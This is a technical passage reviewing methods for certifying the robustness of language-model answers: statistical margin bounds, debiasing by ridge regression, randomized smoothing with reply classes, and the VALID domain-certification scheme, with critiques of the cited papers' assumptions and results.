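$$\rho(x,y) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert} .$$

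The numerator is the correct answer's lead in logits. If there are two possible answers, the lead is 0.8 and the weight difference has length 2, then the margin is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the features must move at least 0.4 before the answer changes.

A perturbation shifts this margin by $f = \rho(x+\delta x, y) - \rho(x,y)$, and the answer stays right as long as $\rho + f$ is positive. The true distribution of $\delta x$ may be complicated, so Zhou and colleagues compare it with a simple one. They choose a box, which is a range for each coordinate, and use the uniform distribution on it as a reference. Two numbers connect the distributions:

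- $\epsilon_B$ is an upper bound on the probability that a perturbation falls outside the box.
- $K$ limits how concentrated the perturbations are inside it. No region of the box may have more than $K$ times its probability under the uniform distribution. (Zhou and colleagues write $K$ as a density bound multiplied by the volume of the box.)

The true probability of a wrong answer is then at most $K$ times its probability under the uniform distribution, plus $\epsilon_B$. To keep this bound at or below $\phi$, the uniform probability must be at most $(\phi - \epsilon_B)/K$. This limit determines how large the margin must be.

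Let $R$ be the largest shift of the margin, in either direction, anywhere in the box. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the mean and variance of the shift under the uniform distribution, and let $\kappa = \ln\big(K/(\phi-\epsilon_B)\big)$. The prompt certifies if

$$\rho(x,y) > -\mu + \min(\xi_H, \xi_B),$$

$$\xi_H = R\sqrt{2\kappa}, \qquad \xi_B = \tfrac{2}{3}R\kappa + \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{2}{3}R\kappa\right)^2 + 2\kappa\nu} .$$

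The term $\xi_H$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality and $\xi_B$ from Bernstein's, which also uses the variance. The term $-\mu$ accounts for the bias that perturbations introduce. If perturbations reduce the margin by 0.5 on average, the prompt needs an extra 0.5 of margin to be certified.

With thousands of coordinates, $K$ can be enormous. If perturbations are spread evenly over only half of each coordinate's range, 4,096 coordinates give $K = 2^{4096}$, and even the Hoeffding term is about $75R$. Remark F.3 avoids this for a linear final layer, where the shift in the lead over one rival depends only on how far $\delta x$ moves in a single direction. The box then reduces to an interval $[l, u]$, half the interval's width replaces $R$, and the variance is $(u-l)^2/12$. Each rival gets its own interval and its own share of $\phi$, and the prompt is certified only if it passes against every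 rival.

Even on a line, the density assumption fails for edits to text. If there are 200 equally likely layouts, the lead can shift by at most 200 different amounts. Each has a probability of at least 0.5%, but any single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so no finite $K$ can bound the ratio between the two. Placing the points outside the box doesn't help, because $\epsilon_B$ must stay below $\phi$. The assumption also fails for typos and any other edits to a text of limited length. Taken literally, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the perturbations that Zhou and colleagues test.

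### The largest fall is a better threshold

Suppose there is one rival and perturbations shift the margin by an amount distributed uniformly between −1.5 and 0.5. The mean is −0.5, the variance is 1/3 and half the width is 1. With $\phi = 0.1$, $K = 1$ and $\epsilon_B = 0$, $\kappa$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Hoeffding's condition requires a margin of $0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65$, and Bernstein's requires $0.5 + 3.51 = 4.01$.

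No perturbation in the box reduces the margin by more than 1.5, so if the margin is above 1.5, the answer can't change anywhere in the box. This range rule compares the margin with the largest fall in the box, and requires no inequality, failure ratio or density assumption. When the margin is larger than that fall, only perturbations outside the box can change the answer, and their probability is at most $\epsilon_B$.

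Zhou and colleagues don't compare their theorem with the range rule, but it follows from their definitions that at $\phi = 0.1$ both of their conditions always demand more. The box contains at least $1-\epsilon_B$ of the true distribution and can't contain more than $K$, so $K \geq 1-\epsilon_B$. Therefore

$$\frac{K}{\phi-\epsilon_B} \;\geq\; \frac{1-\epsilon_B}{\phi-\epsilon_B} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\phi} = 10,$$

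and $\kappa$ is at least 2.30. This makes $\xi_H$ at least $2.14R$. Since $\xi_B$ is at least $\tfrac{4}{3}R\kappa$, it is at least $3.07R$. The mean shift can't exceed $R$, so subtracting it lowers either demand by at most $R$. Hoeffding's condition therefore demands at least $1.14R$ and Bernstein's at least $2.07R$. The range rule never demands more than $R$, because no fall in the box is larger than that.

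For a single interval of half-width $h$, the largest fall is $-\mu + h$, while Hoeffding's condition requires at least $-\mu + 2.14h$ and Bernstein's requires more. Either condition could require less than the range rule only if the operator allowed more than 60.7% of perturbations to fail.

These inequalities give weak bounds here because they are designed for averages of many independent quantities, while a certificate for one prompt concerns a single shift. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the benefit of averaging with Chebyshev's inequality, whose bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number $n$ of averaged variables grows. Hoeffding's bound shrinks even faster. For the average of 100 independent shifts between −1 and 1, it shows that a fall of more than 0.21 below the mean has a probability of at most 10%. For one shift,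 the figure is 2.15, which is more than the width of the interval.

### When a small variance helps

Chebyshev's inequality can require less than the range rule if the operator uses the measured variance of the shifts. At $\phi = 0.1$ it requires $-\mu + 3.16\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the true mean and standard deviation. This is less than the largest fall if $\sigma$ is less than 32% of the distance from the mean to the worst shift. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version, reduces the multiplier from 3.16 to 3.

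The following table compares the evenly spread shifts with shifts that have the same mean and the same extremes but cluster more tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Rule | Margin needed, evenly spread shifts | Margin needed, clustered shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Range rule | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cantelli | 2.23 | 1.10 |
| Chebyshev | 2.33 | 1.13 |
| Hoeffding | 2.65 | at least 2.65 |
| Bernstein | 4.01 | at least 4.01 |

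Chebyshev's inequality certifies a prompt with a margin of 1.2 if the shifts are clustered, but none of these rules certifies it if the shifts are evenly spread. Clustering can't lower the margin that the last two rules require, because they use the variance of the uniform reference distribution, and a tighter cluster only increases $K$. The same would be true of Chebyshev's inequality if the operator used the uniform distribution's variance. It would then require a margin of $-\mu + 1.83h$, which is always more than the range rule requires.

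Zhou and colleagues note that their theorem also works with Chebyshev's or Cantelli's inequality and that these are less conservative. In their experiments, they certified more prompts with Chebyshev's inequality than with Hoeffding's.

The range rule has a different weakness, because one extreme perturbation can greatly raise the margin it requires. If one layout in a thousand reduces the margin by 10, the largest fall is 10, however harmless the others are. An operator who knows the distribution can shrink the box to leave out such cases, as long as their total probability stays within the failure ratio. For the evenly spread shifts, leaving out the worst tenth reduces the required margin to 1.3, the lowest that meets the target.

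The mean in Remark F.3 also needs correcting. The remark gives the mean of a uniform distribution on the interval from $l$ to $u$ as $(u-l)/2$, which is right only if $l = 0$. The correct mean is $(l+u)/2$. For the interval from −1.5 to 0.5, the printed formula gives 1 instead of −0.5, which wrongly implies that perturbations help the model on average. Hoeffding's condition would then require a margin of only 1.15 and would certify a prompt with a margin of 1.2, even though 15% of perturbations change the answer and the certificate allows only 10%.

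### The label can go, but the copies come back

The margin certificate uses the correct answer $y$, which Zhou and colleagues test against each competing answer in their experiments. But the proof does not require $y$ to be correct. If the model's own top answer $a$ replaces $y$, the same conditions certify that $a$ remains the top answer for at least $1-\phi$ of perturbations. This substitution also turned the synonym certificates into claims about stability, and in both cases a wrong answer can be certified.

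Avoiding extra passes is harder. Remark F.3 gives the mean and variance of the uniform distribution "without the need of sampling", but only when the interval is known. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that certifying a single prompt requires either perturbed copies of it or information about the distribution of perturbations. In their experiments, they estimate the ends of the interval from half of each prompt's perturbed copies and test the certificate on the other half. For layout changes, 70 of the 200 layouts were available at the testing stage, so each interval is estimated from about 35 copies.

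They make no allowance for the chance that these copies were unrepresentative. If the interval starts at the lowest of 35 sampled shifts, a new shift has, on average, a 1 in 36 chance of falling below it. In the theorem, $\epsilon_B$ has to cover such cases, but a sample can bound it only with some probability of error. The certificate for one prompt should therefore include an error level $\psi$ as well as a failure ratio.

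When the interval comes from the prompt's own copies, the range rule is the same as counting unchanged answers, because the margin exceeds the largest sampled fall exactly when none of the sampled copies changed the answer. For $\phi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 0.05$, 29 unchanged answers are enough to certify a prompt. With 35, the confidence rises from 95% to 97.5%. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's conditions use the same copies but require a larger margin, so they certify fewer prompts.

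### Allowing for sampling error

Chebyshev's inequality uses more information than a count, since it takes account of how close each copy came to changing the answer. But its mean and standard deviation are also estimates. As Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, point out, substituting estimates for the true values can give unreliable results. They extend a corrected inequality that Saw and colleagues published in 1984. If $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$ independent samples, then for the next one

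$$\Pr\big(|f_{N+1} - \mu_N| \geq \lambda\sigma_N\big) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N+1}\left\lfloor \frac{(N+1)(N^2 - 1 + N\lambda^2)}{N^2\lambda^2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. For a probability of 10%, this raises the multiplier from 3.16 to 3.48 with 35 samples and to 3.18 with 100.

Even with that correction, the inequality gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate does. Its probability covers both the $N$ samples and the new perturbation, so the failure ratio is at most 10% on average over all the sets of samples the operator might have drawn, but could be much higher for an unlucky set. The simplest way to limit this risk is to reduce the average. If the average failure ratio is at most 0.5%, the ratio can exceed 10% for at most one set in 20, which matches $\phi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 0.05$. But the inequality then needs at least 199 copies and a multiplier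 of about 14.2. A sharper argument might reduce these numbers, but it would have to reduce them a great deal to compete with the counting method, which needs 29 copies.

Pautov and colleagues tackle the same problem for pictures. They record $Z$, the largest change in any answer's probability, and want to show that it rarely reaches $d$, half the gap between the top two. For any positive $t$,

$$\Pr(Z \geq d) \;\leq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}} .$$

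The exponential weights large changes much more heavily than small ones, and the operator can choose the $t$ that gives the lowest bound. Pautov and colleagues warn that a sample average may fall below the true average, which would make the bound too low. They therefore calculate it from 30 separate batches of 200 perturbed copies of each picture (6,000 copies in total), take the highest result and divide it by 0.9.

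They report certificates with a failure probability below $10^{-10}$, whereas counting unchanged answers would require at least 10,000 of them to reach even $10^{-4}$. They can do this because their proof assumes that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean, which rules out very rare but very large changes. If one perturbation in 100,000 changes the answer, there is a 94% chance that it doesn't appear among 6,000 copies, and nothing in the samples then shows that the assumption is false.

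One of their results suggests that this may happen. With a normally trained classifier and pictures altered in both scale and brightness, they certified 10.4% of pictures at the $10^{-10}$ level, but only 10.2% stayed correct at every setting on a grid. If both figures come from the same 500 pictures, at least one certified picture failed at a grid setting. Its failures probably extend to enough nearby settings to make their total probability at least one in ten billion.

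The operator could save computation by reusing measured statistics if perturbations shifted the margin by similar amounts on every prompt. The operator would measure the shifts once, before deployment, and then need only the margin from each new prompt's single run. But the bias depends on the prompt, as the ReLU example showed, so the operator would first have to find out how much the shifts vary between prompts.

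## Correcting the average shift, and how many prompts then certify

The average shift differs from prompt to prompt, but some of that variation may be predictable from the model's own features. If so, an operator can subtract the predicted shift to bring the logits closer to their unperturbed values. Zhou and colleagues call this debiasing. In their tests, it usually raised both accuracy on perturbed prompts and the share of prompts that certify, but it lowered accuracy on unperturbed prompts.

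### Fitting the correction

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from each answer's logit. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 23 combinations of a model, a two-answer task and a type of perturbation. They searched for constants that did well on both accuracy and tolerance, which is their bound on how far a logit shifts, and found them for only seven combinations. The search also used labels to compare accuracies.

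Their main method makes the correction depend on the prompt and needs no labels:

1. Run the model on some clean prompts and on perturbed copies of each. Record the features that enter the final layer and the logits of the permitted answers.
2. For each copy, subtract the clean logits from the perturbed ones to get the shifts.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the shifts from the copy's features.
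4. Subtract the predicted shifts from the logits of every prompt that arrives later.

The third step uses ridge regression. Each row of a matrix $\Psi$ contains the features of one copy, followed by a 1, and the same row of $F$ contains that copy's shifts. Ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert \Psi W - F \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures the prediction error. The second discourages large weights, so that the formula doesn't fit noise. The best weights have an exact solution, which requires no gradient descent:

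$$W = (\Psi^\top \Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Psi^\top F .$$

Zhou and colleagues then add a constant halfway between the largest and smallest remaining errors. This makes the worst error as small as possible, but the constant depends only on the two most extreme copies.

For layouts, the correction was fit to 10,000 pairs, from 100 prompts in 100 layouts each. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 features at this point, so each answer gets 4,097 weights. Only 100 different prompts were probably enough to learn them because the features in each task varied mainly along four or five directions. The method may work less well on tasks with more varied features.

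The correction adds almost no computation when the model answers a prompt. If the final layer computes a logit as $w_j \cdot x$ and the predicted shift is $v_j \cdot x + \beta_j$, the corrected logit is $(w_j - v_j)\cdot x - \beta_j$. The operator can therefore store $w_j - v_j$ in place of $w_j$, add $-\beta_j$ as a bias, and run the model as before.

Merging the correction changes the final layer's weights, but subtracting the prediction afterwards gives the same result without changing them, so debiasing still counts as training-free. Keeping the correction separate is also safer for a model with several uses, because merging would change the logits of the same answer tokens in every other task. Both methods require access to the model's features.

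### An older correction without pairs

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a simpler correction that needs no labels or extra runs. It averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of prompts and subtracts that average. Earlier methods had estimated the model's preference for certain answers from an empty input such as "N/A". Those estimates failed on tasks that compare two sentences, because a model may treat two copies of "N/A" as a matching pair.

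In a comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, Batch Calibration raised average accuracy on all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread between layouts on six. LoRA training on varied layouts reduced the spread on only one, even though it used labels.

However, Batch Calibration's performance dropped more than that of the other methods when 90% of the examples had the same right answer. If 90% of messages are complaints, the average score for "complaint" should be high, and subtracting it pushes the model towards "enquiry". Debiasing avoids this error because it compares two versions of the same message, which have the same right answer. The more common answer still has more influence on the regression, so the correction may suit complaints better than enquiries.

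### When subtracting the average helps

In a task with two answers, a single score can decide between them, with a negative score giving one answer and a positive score the other. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four cases, illustrated here with invented numbers for two prompts whose clean scores are −1 and 1:

| Effect of perturbations | Average scores after perturbation | Best constant correction |
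|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | −0.1 and 1.9 | subtract 0.9 |
| Both scores fall | −1.9 and 0.1 | add 0.9 |
| Both move towards zero | −0.1 and 0.1 | none helps both |
| Both move away from zero | −1.9 and 1.9 | none needed |

A correction that depends on the prompt can help in the third case, but only if the regression uses features besides the score to distinguish the two prompts. Multiplying the scores by ten would restore the averages to −1 and 1, but every score would stay on the same side of zero, so no answer would change.

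All four cases occurred when Zhou and colleagues applied the prompt-dependent correction to 24 tasks with Llama and random layouts. Debiasing raised accuracy on perturbed prompts in 15 tasks and lowered it in nine. The layouts had improved accuracy in eight tasks, and debiasing then reduced it in five of those. On the worst task, the layouts lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, but debiasing lowered it by another 24.6.

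An operator without labels can't measure these gains and losses, but can check the calibration runs for the pattern in the table by grouping prompts by their original answer and comparing how each group's scores move. If both groups move in the same direction, there is a shared shift for debiasing to correct, but if they move towards each other, a constant correction won't help.

### Tasks chosen for the damage

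The main results come from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Zhou and colleagues used language tasks from the large Natural Instructions collection, such as choosing the ending of a story or detecting threats in online comments. They measured balanced accuracy, which is calculated separately for the examples with each correct answer and then averaged, so a model can't score well just by giving the most common answer.

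They kept a task for a given model only if balanced accuracy was at least 70% on clean prompts and perturbations reduced it by more than 1%. This left 19 task-model combinations for layouts and 16 for text perturbations (typos, markup and invisible characters). In each combination, they used 70 prompts to test the correction and held back 30 for other measurements.

This selection makes sense for studying a remedy, since debiasing can't restore accuracy that was never lost, but it makes the average benefit look larger than an operator should expect. On the six selected Llama tasks, debiasing raised accuracy in perturbed layouts by an average of 13.9 points. On the 18 others in the wider test, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, almost entirely because one task lost 24.6 points. The perturbed layouts had lowered accuracy on those 18 tasks by less than a point on average, so there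 was little to recover.

Many tasks may be like those 18. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added irrelevant context to statistics questions and found no consistent change in accuracy across 26 models. Individual answers can still change when average accuracy doesn't, but there may then be no steady shift to subtract. An operator also needs labels to apply the accuracy filter.

### Accuracy recovered and accuracy lost

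The next table gives averages over the selected tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column, calculated from the results for each task, gives the share of incoming prompts that must be perturbed before debiasing raises overall accuracy.

| | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Relative change on clean prompts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layouts | 20.1% (−102.5 to 65.7) | −4.9% (−10.9 to −2.3) | 24% |
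| Olmo, layouts | 67.8% (34.7 to 91.2) | −3.7% (−10.4 to −0.2) | 24% |
| Qwen, layouts | 93.4% (88.4 to 98.1) | −2.9% (−7.1 to −0.6) | 14% |
| Llama, text | 66.4% (34.0 to 82.8) | −16.4% (−33.7 to −5.1) | 55% |
| Olmo, text | 51.1% (33.7 to 76.4) | −12.8% (−20.8 to −4.9) | 50% |
| Qwen, text | 55.2% (−20.8 to 97.6) | −1.1% (−1.7 to 0.0) | 30% |

The intervals come from resampling three to eight tasks, so they describe differences among the selected tasks, not the whole range an operator might meet. Llama's figure of 20.1% is also misleading. On a task about recognising stereotypes, layouts lowered the score by 2.3 points and debiasing lowered it by another 3.9, which counts as a recovery of −170%. Debiasing recovered about 61% of the total points lost across all six tasks.

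Debiasing lowers accuracy on clean prompts because the system can't detect which prompts are perturbed and so corrects all of them. With text perturbations, it raises overall accuracy for Llama and Olmo only if about half of the prompts or more are perturbed. The worst case was Llama answering questions from two supplied facts, where debiasing raised accuracy on perturbed text by 2.3 points but lowered it on clean text by 36.3. It would help there only if more than 94% of prompts were perturbed.

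Zhou and colleagues propose controlling this trade-off by adding $\alpha\lVert\Psi_c W\rVert^2$ to the quantity that the regression minimises. Here $\Psi_c$ contains the features of the clean prompts, and $\Psi_c W$ is the correction that the formula would apply to them. The added term keeps this correction small when $\alpha$ is positive and favours a larger one when $\alpha$ is negative.

On one of Qwen's story tasks, the penalty worked as intended. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ removed a loss of 3.8 points on clean prompts and kept the full gain of 29.3 on perturbed ones. On another, only negative values removed the loss. On a third, the change in clean accuracy went from +10 points at $\alpha = -0.05$ to −33 at $-0.01$. These accuracies come from only 30 prompts, so some of that jump is probably chance, and choosing $\alpha$ from so few would be risky. Choosing it by accuracy also requires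 labels. An operator without them could choose the value that changes the fewest clean answers for a given improvement in stability.

### Why a correction can certify more prompts

In the earlier example of clustered shifts, Chebyshev's inequality required a lead of 1.13, of which 0.5 made up for the average fall. If debiasing cancels that fall and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the requirement drops to 0.63, so a prompt with a lead of 0.8 now certifies.

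This certificate compares the original model's answer to the clean prompt with the corrected model's answers to perturbed copies. The two models may give different answers to the clean prompt, so an operator who wants the certificate to cover that prompt must also check that their answers match. The check needs no extra inference pass, because both models' logits are computed from the same features.

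The label-free tolerance for each logit shrank in nearly every test. For layouts, it shrank by an average of 84% for Llama, 66% for Olmo and 77% for Qwen. But a smaller tolerance doesn't guarantee better answers. On Llama's stereotype task, it shrank by 95% while accuracy on perturbed prompts fell. The share of certified answers is therefore more informative than the tolerance.

### How many prompts certify

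To find this share, Zhou and colleagues applied their margin certificate to the 70 test prompts in each combination, with a failure ratio of 0.1. The table shows the average percentage certified before and after debiasing:

| | Chebyshev | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layouts | 7.9 → 17.4 | 0 → 6.9 |
| Olmo, layouts | 8.9 → 36.4 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| Qwen, layouts | 9.4 → 55.7 | 0 → 27.4 |
| Llama, text | 20.7 → 29.5 | 4.8 → 6.2 |
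| Olmo, text | 8.8 → 13.5 | 2.7 → 1.6 |
| Qwen, text | 32.4 → 63.8 | 12.4 → 31.0 |

These rates used true labels and perturbed copies of every test prompt, so they don't show what an operator could certify from a single run without labels.

The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Chebyshev's inequality, the certified share rose in 26 of the 35 combinations, stayed at zero in four and fell in five. It rose from 0 to 94.3% when Qwen chose titles for short stories, but fell from 12.9% to 8.6% when Llama chose the option that made a story consistent. For layouts after debiasing, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 37% for Llama and from 21% to 78% for Qwen.

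For layouts, the share of prompts certified fell most in Llama's choice of story endings, from 18.6% to 2.9%, even though debiasing raised accuracy in perturbed layouts by 25.1 points. Accuracy improves as soon as a score crosses to the correct side of zero, but a certificate requires a margin of several standard deviations. The correction probably moved many scores just across zero and reduced some of the larger margins.

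### Checking the certified prompts

Zhou and colleagues then tested the certified prompts on held-out perturbed copies. After debiasing, balanced accuracy on prompts certified with Chebyshev's inequality was between 91.9% and 100%, depending on the task and model. These averages are consistent with the certificates, which guarantee at least 90% for each prompt.

But an average can't show that every certificate is true. The lowest figure comes from Olmo on the task about consistent stories, where only five of the 70 prompts certified. All five certificates could be true if the errors were evenly spread, but if all the errors came from one prompt, it was right less than 85% of the time and its certificate was false. Reporting the failure ratio for each prompt would have shown whether any certificate was false.

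The rule also fails to certify many prompts that are safe. On the questions with two supplied facts, only 2.9% of prompts certified after debiasing, yet Qwen correctly answered 97.8% of the perturbed copies of the uncertified prompts. If we treat balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy, the uncertified prompts failed 2.2% of the time on average, so at most 22% of them can have failed more than a tenth of the time, and at least 78% met the target in the tested layouts.

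Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice answer must pass a separate test against every rival. If three rivals split a failure ratio of 0.1 equally, Chebyshev's inequality requires 5.5 standard deviations for each, instead of the 3.2 required for a single rival. Counting unchanged answers avoids splitting the ratio because it checks only whether the answer stays the same. The operator could probably certify many of the missed prompts by counting, using the same copies.

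### Corrections inside the network

When a model writes a longer answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so correcting the logits of a few permitted answers isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting an earlier layer of Qwen. They recorded the features of the last prompt token with and without text perturbations, found the direction in which the differences between the two varied most, and fitted a correction only along that direction.

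They tested this on two sets of factual questions, a set of mathematics problems and a summarisation task, with 100 prompts for fitting and 175 for testing. Corrections at layer 8 recovered 69–112% of the lost performance. A figure above 100% means the corrected model did better on perturbed prompts than the original did on clean ones. Corrections at layer 16 recovered 56–80%, and corrections at layer 32 made every task worse. They don't report the effect on clean prompts in these tests.

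Other work on internal corrections gives mixed results. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) shifted hidden features along one direction for each type of misleading hint, which corrected a meaningful share of the errors while preserving most correct answers. But *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that aligning the hidden features of clean and perturbed instructions was far less effective than its best remedy. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried to move the model's attention away from tokens damaged by typos, but this did not recover the lost accuracy. These methods all differ from debiasing, so they neither confirm nor refute its results.

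Zhou and colleagues presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. A replication would be most useful on tasks chosen without regard to how much perturbations harm them. Replication alone would not be enough for the results on longer answers, because they measure average performance and carry no certificate.

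## Certifying properties of generated text

The certificates described so far apply to models that choose one of a few permitted answers. Many companies use models that write whole replies, and a certificate for those models should not require the wording to stay the same. If a customer asks about returns, "You can send it back within 30 days" and "We accept returns for 30 days" are equally good replies, but a test that requires identical text would count the difference as a failure.

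Small differences also spread because each token depends on the ones before it. If a typo in the prompt gave each token a 1% chance of changing, a 100-token reply would stay identical only 37% of the time.

Voting has the same problem, because a reply would rarely get a majority if every wording counted as a separate answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible replies of 20 tokens. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore sort replies into a few classes before counting votes.

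The operator has to choose a property that a checker can test, such as whether a reply stays on topic or contains harmful instructions. The checker may be a list of banned words, a classifier, another language model or a person. It gives a yes or no for each reply, and the operator can count these results as before.

### Errors by the checker

The count then describes the checker's verdicts, and some of those will be wrong. Suppose a share $p$ of replies really has the property, and the checker misjudges a share $\epsilon$ of the replies that have it and the same share of those that don't. It approves a share $q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon$ of all replies, so

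$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon} .$$

If the Clopper–Pearson bound shows that the checker approves at least 90% of replies, and the checker misjudges 5% of replies with the property and 5% of those without it, then at least 94.4% of replies have the property. Seferis and colleagues also prove that an operator who doesn't know the error rate $\epsilon$ can still use 90% as the lower bound on the share of replies with the property, as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half.

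Both results depend on the two kinds of error being equally common. A checker that approves every good reply and 40% of the bad ones would approve 90% of replies when only 83.3% are good, so the uncorrected figure would be too high. The formula also needs the exact error rate. If 5% is only an upper limit and the checker makes no mistakes, the correction raises a true 90% to 94.4%.

A safer rule is to subtract the largest share of replies that the checker could have approved wrongly. If that share is 5%, a bound of 90% becomes 85%. To measure that share, people have to judge whether each reply in a sample has the property, though they don't have to supply right answers. The sample must resemble the replies that the certificate covers.

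### Voting on classes of replies

Seferis and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to vision-language models, which read a picture along with the prompt. They add random noise to many copies of the picture, leave the text unchanged, and take a vote over the classes of the replies. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", or the commands that a robot accepts. For other kinds of replies, a second language model compares each reply with the earlier ones and groups those that mean the same thing.

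If the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps its majority under any change to the picture smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this radius is 0.64 for a vote share of 90% and 1.16 for 99%.

As with other smoothing methods, the certificate covers only the vote, so near the edge of the radius almost half of the noisy copies may still produce harmful text. The vote also returns only a verdict, so the operator has to decide which reply to send, if any.

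The usual recommendation for smoothing is 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of that number is enough, with little loss. They tested this with harmful requests on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using Gemma 2 9B as the checker. On average, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave, and the share of requests certified at a given radius was about 15% lower. Half the radius seems a lot to lose, but 100 copies took only 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, against about 38 seconds for 1,000.

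Processing up to about 50 copies took no longer than producing a single reply, because the processors could work on them in parallel. Fifty copies still required 50 times the computation, and on a busy service other customers' requests would compete for the same capacity. The method covers only changes to the picture, so covering changes to the text would still require noise that hides or deletes words.

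### Keeping a model on its subject

A chatbot for health questions shouldn't help with tax fraud, however a user words the request. *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called VALID that limits how likely off-topic replies are for every possible prompt. It uses a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which is trained only on text about the permitted subject and isn't given the prompt.

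1. The main model writes a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. The system records the reply's probability, $L(y|x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
2. The guide computes $G(y)$, the probability that it would have written the same text by itself.
3. The system sends the reply if $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$, where $k$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.
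4. Otherwise, the main model tries again. After $T$ failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The limit grows with $N$ because the ratio does. If the main model gives every token twice the probability the guide does, the ratio doubles with each token, even in a good reply.

Any reply that passes the test has $L(y|x) \leq 2^{kN} G(y)$. One attempt can therefore return it with at most that probability, and $T$ attempts with at most $T$ times as much. If $M$ is the whole system, then

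$$M(y|x) \;\leq\; 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) .$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right, so the bound holds for typos, new layouts and deliberate attacks alike. Here are two invented replies of 20 tokens, with $k = 5$ and $T = 1$:

| | On-topic reply | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guide's probability per token | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
| Log ratio per token | 2 | 9 |
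| Result of the test | sent | rejected |
| Bound for any prompt | none (above 1) | $2^{100} \cdot 2^{-200} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$ |

The off-topic reply can pass only if the main model gives it a probability of $2^{-100}$ or less, in which case the model will almost never write it. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model produce this text reliably, the text will be rejected every time.

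### Many unlikely replies

The bound applies to each reply separately, so the total probability of an off-topic reply can still be high. Suppose an attack makes the main model sample uniformly from 32 tokens at every step, all leading to off-topic text, and the guide assigns each of these tokens a probability of 1/1,024. There are $32^{20} = 2^{100}$ such replies of 20 tokens, each with a probability of $2^{-100}$. All of them pass the test, so the system goes off topic every time without breaking the bound for any single reply.

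Adding up the bounds would limit the total to $2^{kN} \cdot T$ times the probability that the guide writes an off-topic reply of that length. In the example, that probability would have to be below $2^{-100}$ for the bound to be informative, and no sample of practical size could show that it is.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the total probability of all forbidden replies. Their domain certificate instead bounds the probability of any one forbidden reply. Since nobody can list every forbidden reply, they take the highest bound in a finite test set. They suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply from the test set per year. But if the set contains 1,000 replies and each may have a probability of $10^{-9}$, the certificate allows about 315 of them a year. To stay within one a year, the operator would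 have to divide the limit by the size of the set.

The certificate is still useful against an attacker who wants one particular text, such as an embarrassing statement to publish. It doesn't show that the answer to a question is stable, because the system might answer in one layout and decline in another.

Another drawback is that the guide does not see the prompt, so it gives a reply the same probability whatever the question was. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year," which is a sensible answer to a question about tax reports but bad advice about how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply.

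### Results and requirements

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. With thresholds that rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$. For the medical questions, the main model was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Achieving a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ on the test set required rejecting 15% of on-topic texts.

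VALID only partly meets the four requirements. It is post-hoc because it leaves the main model's weights unchanged and needs only its token probabilities. It is not training-free, since the operator has to train a guide by gradient descent. It doesn't require answers to be marked as right or wrong, but it does require a collection of text on the permitted subject and, for the domain certificate, off-topic text as well.

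With $T = 1$, the main model generates only one reply per prompt, so VALID avoids extra passes of the deployed network. The guide must still process each reply, but the medical guide is about 2% of the size of the main model. Larger values of $T$ let more on-topic replies through, but they require extra runs and raise the bound proportionally.

### A guide that already knows the language

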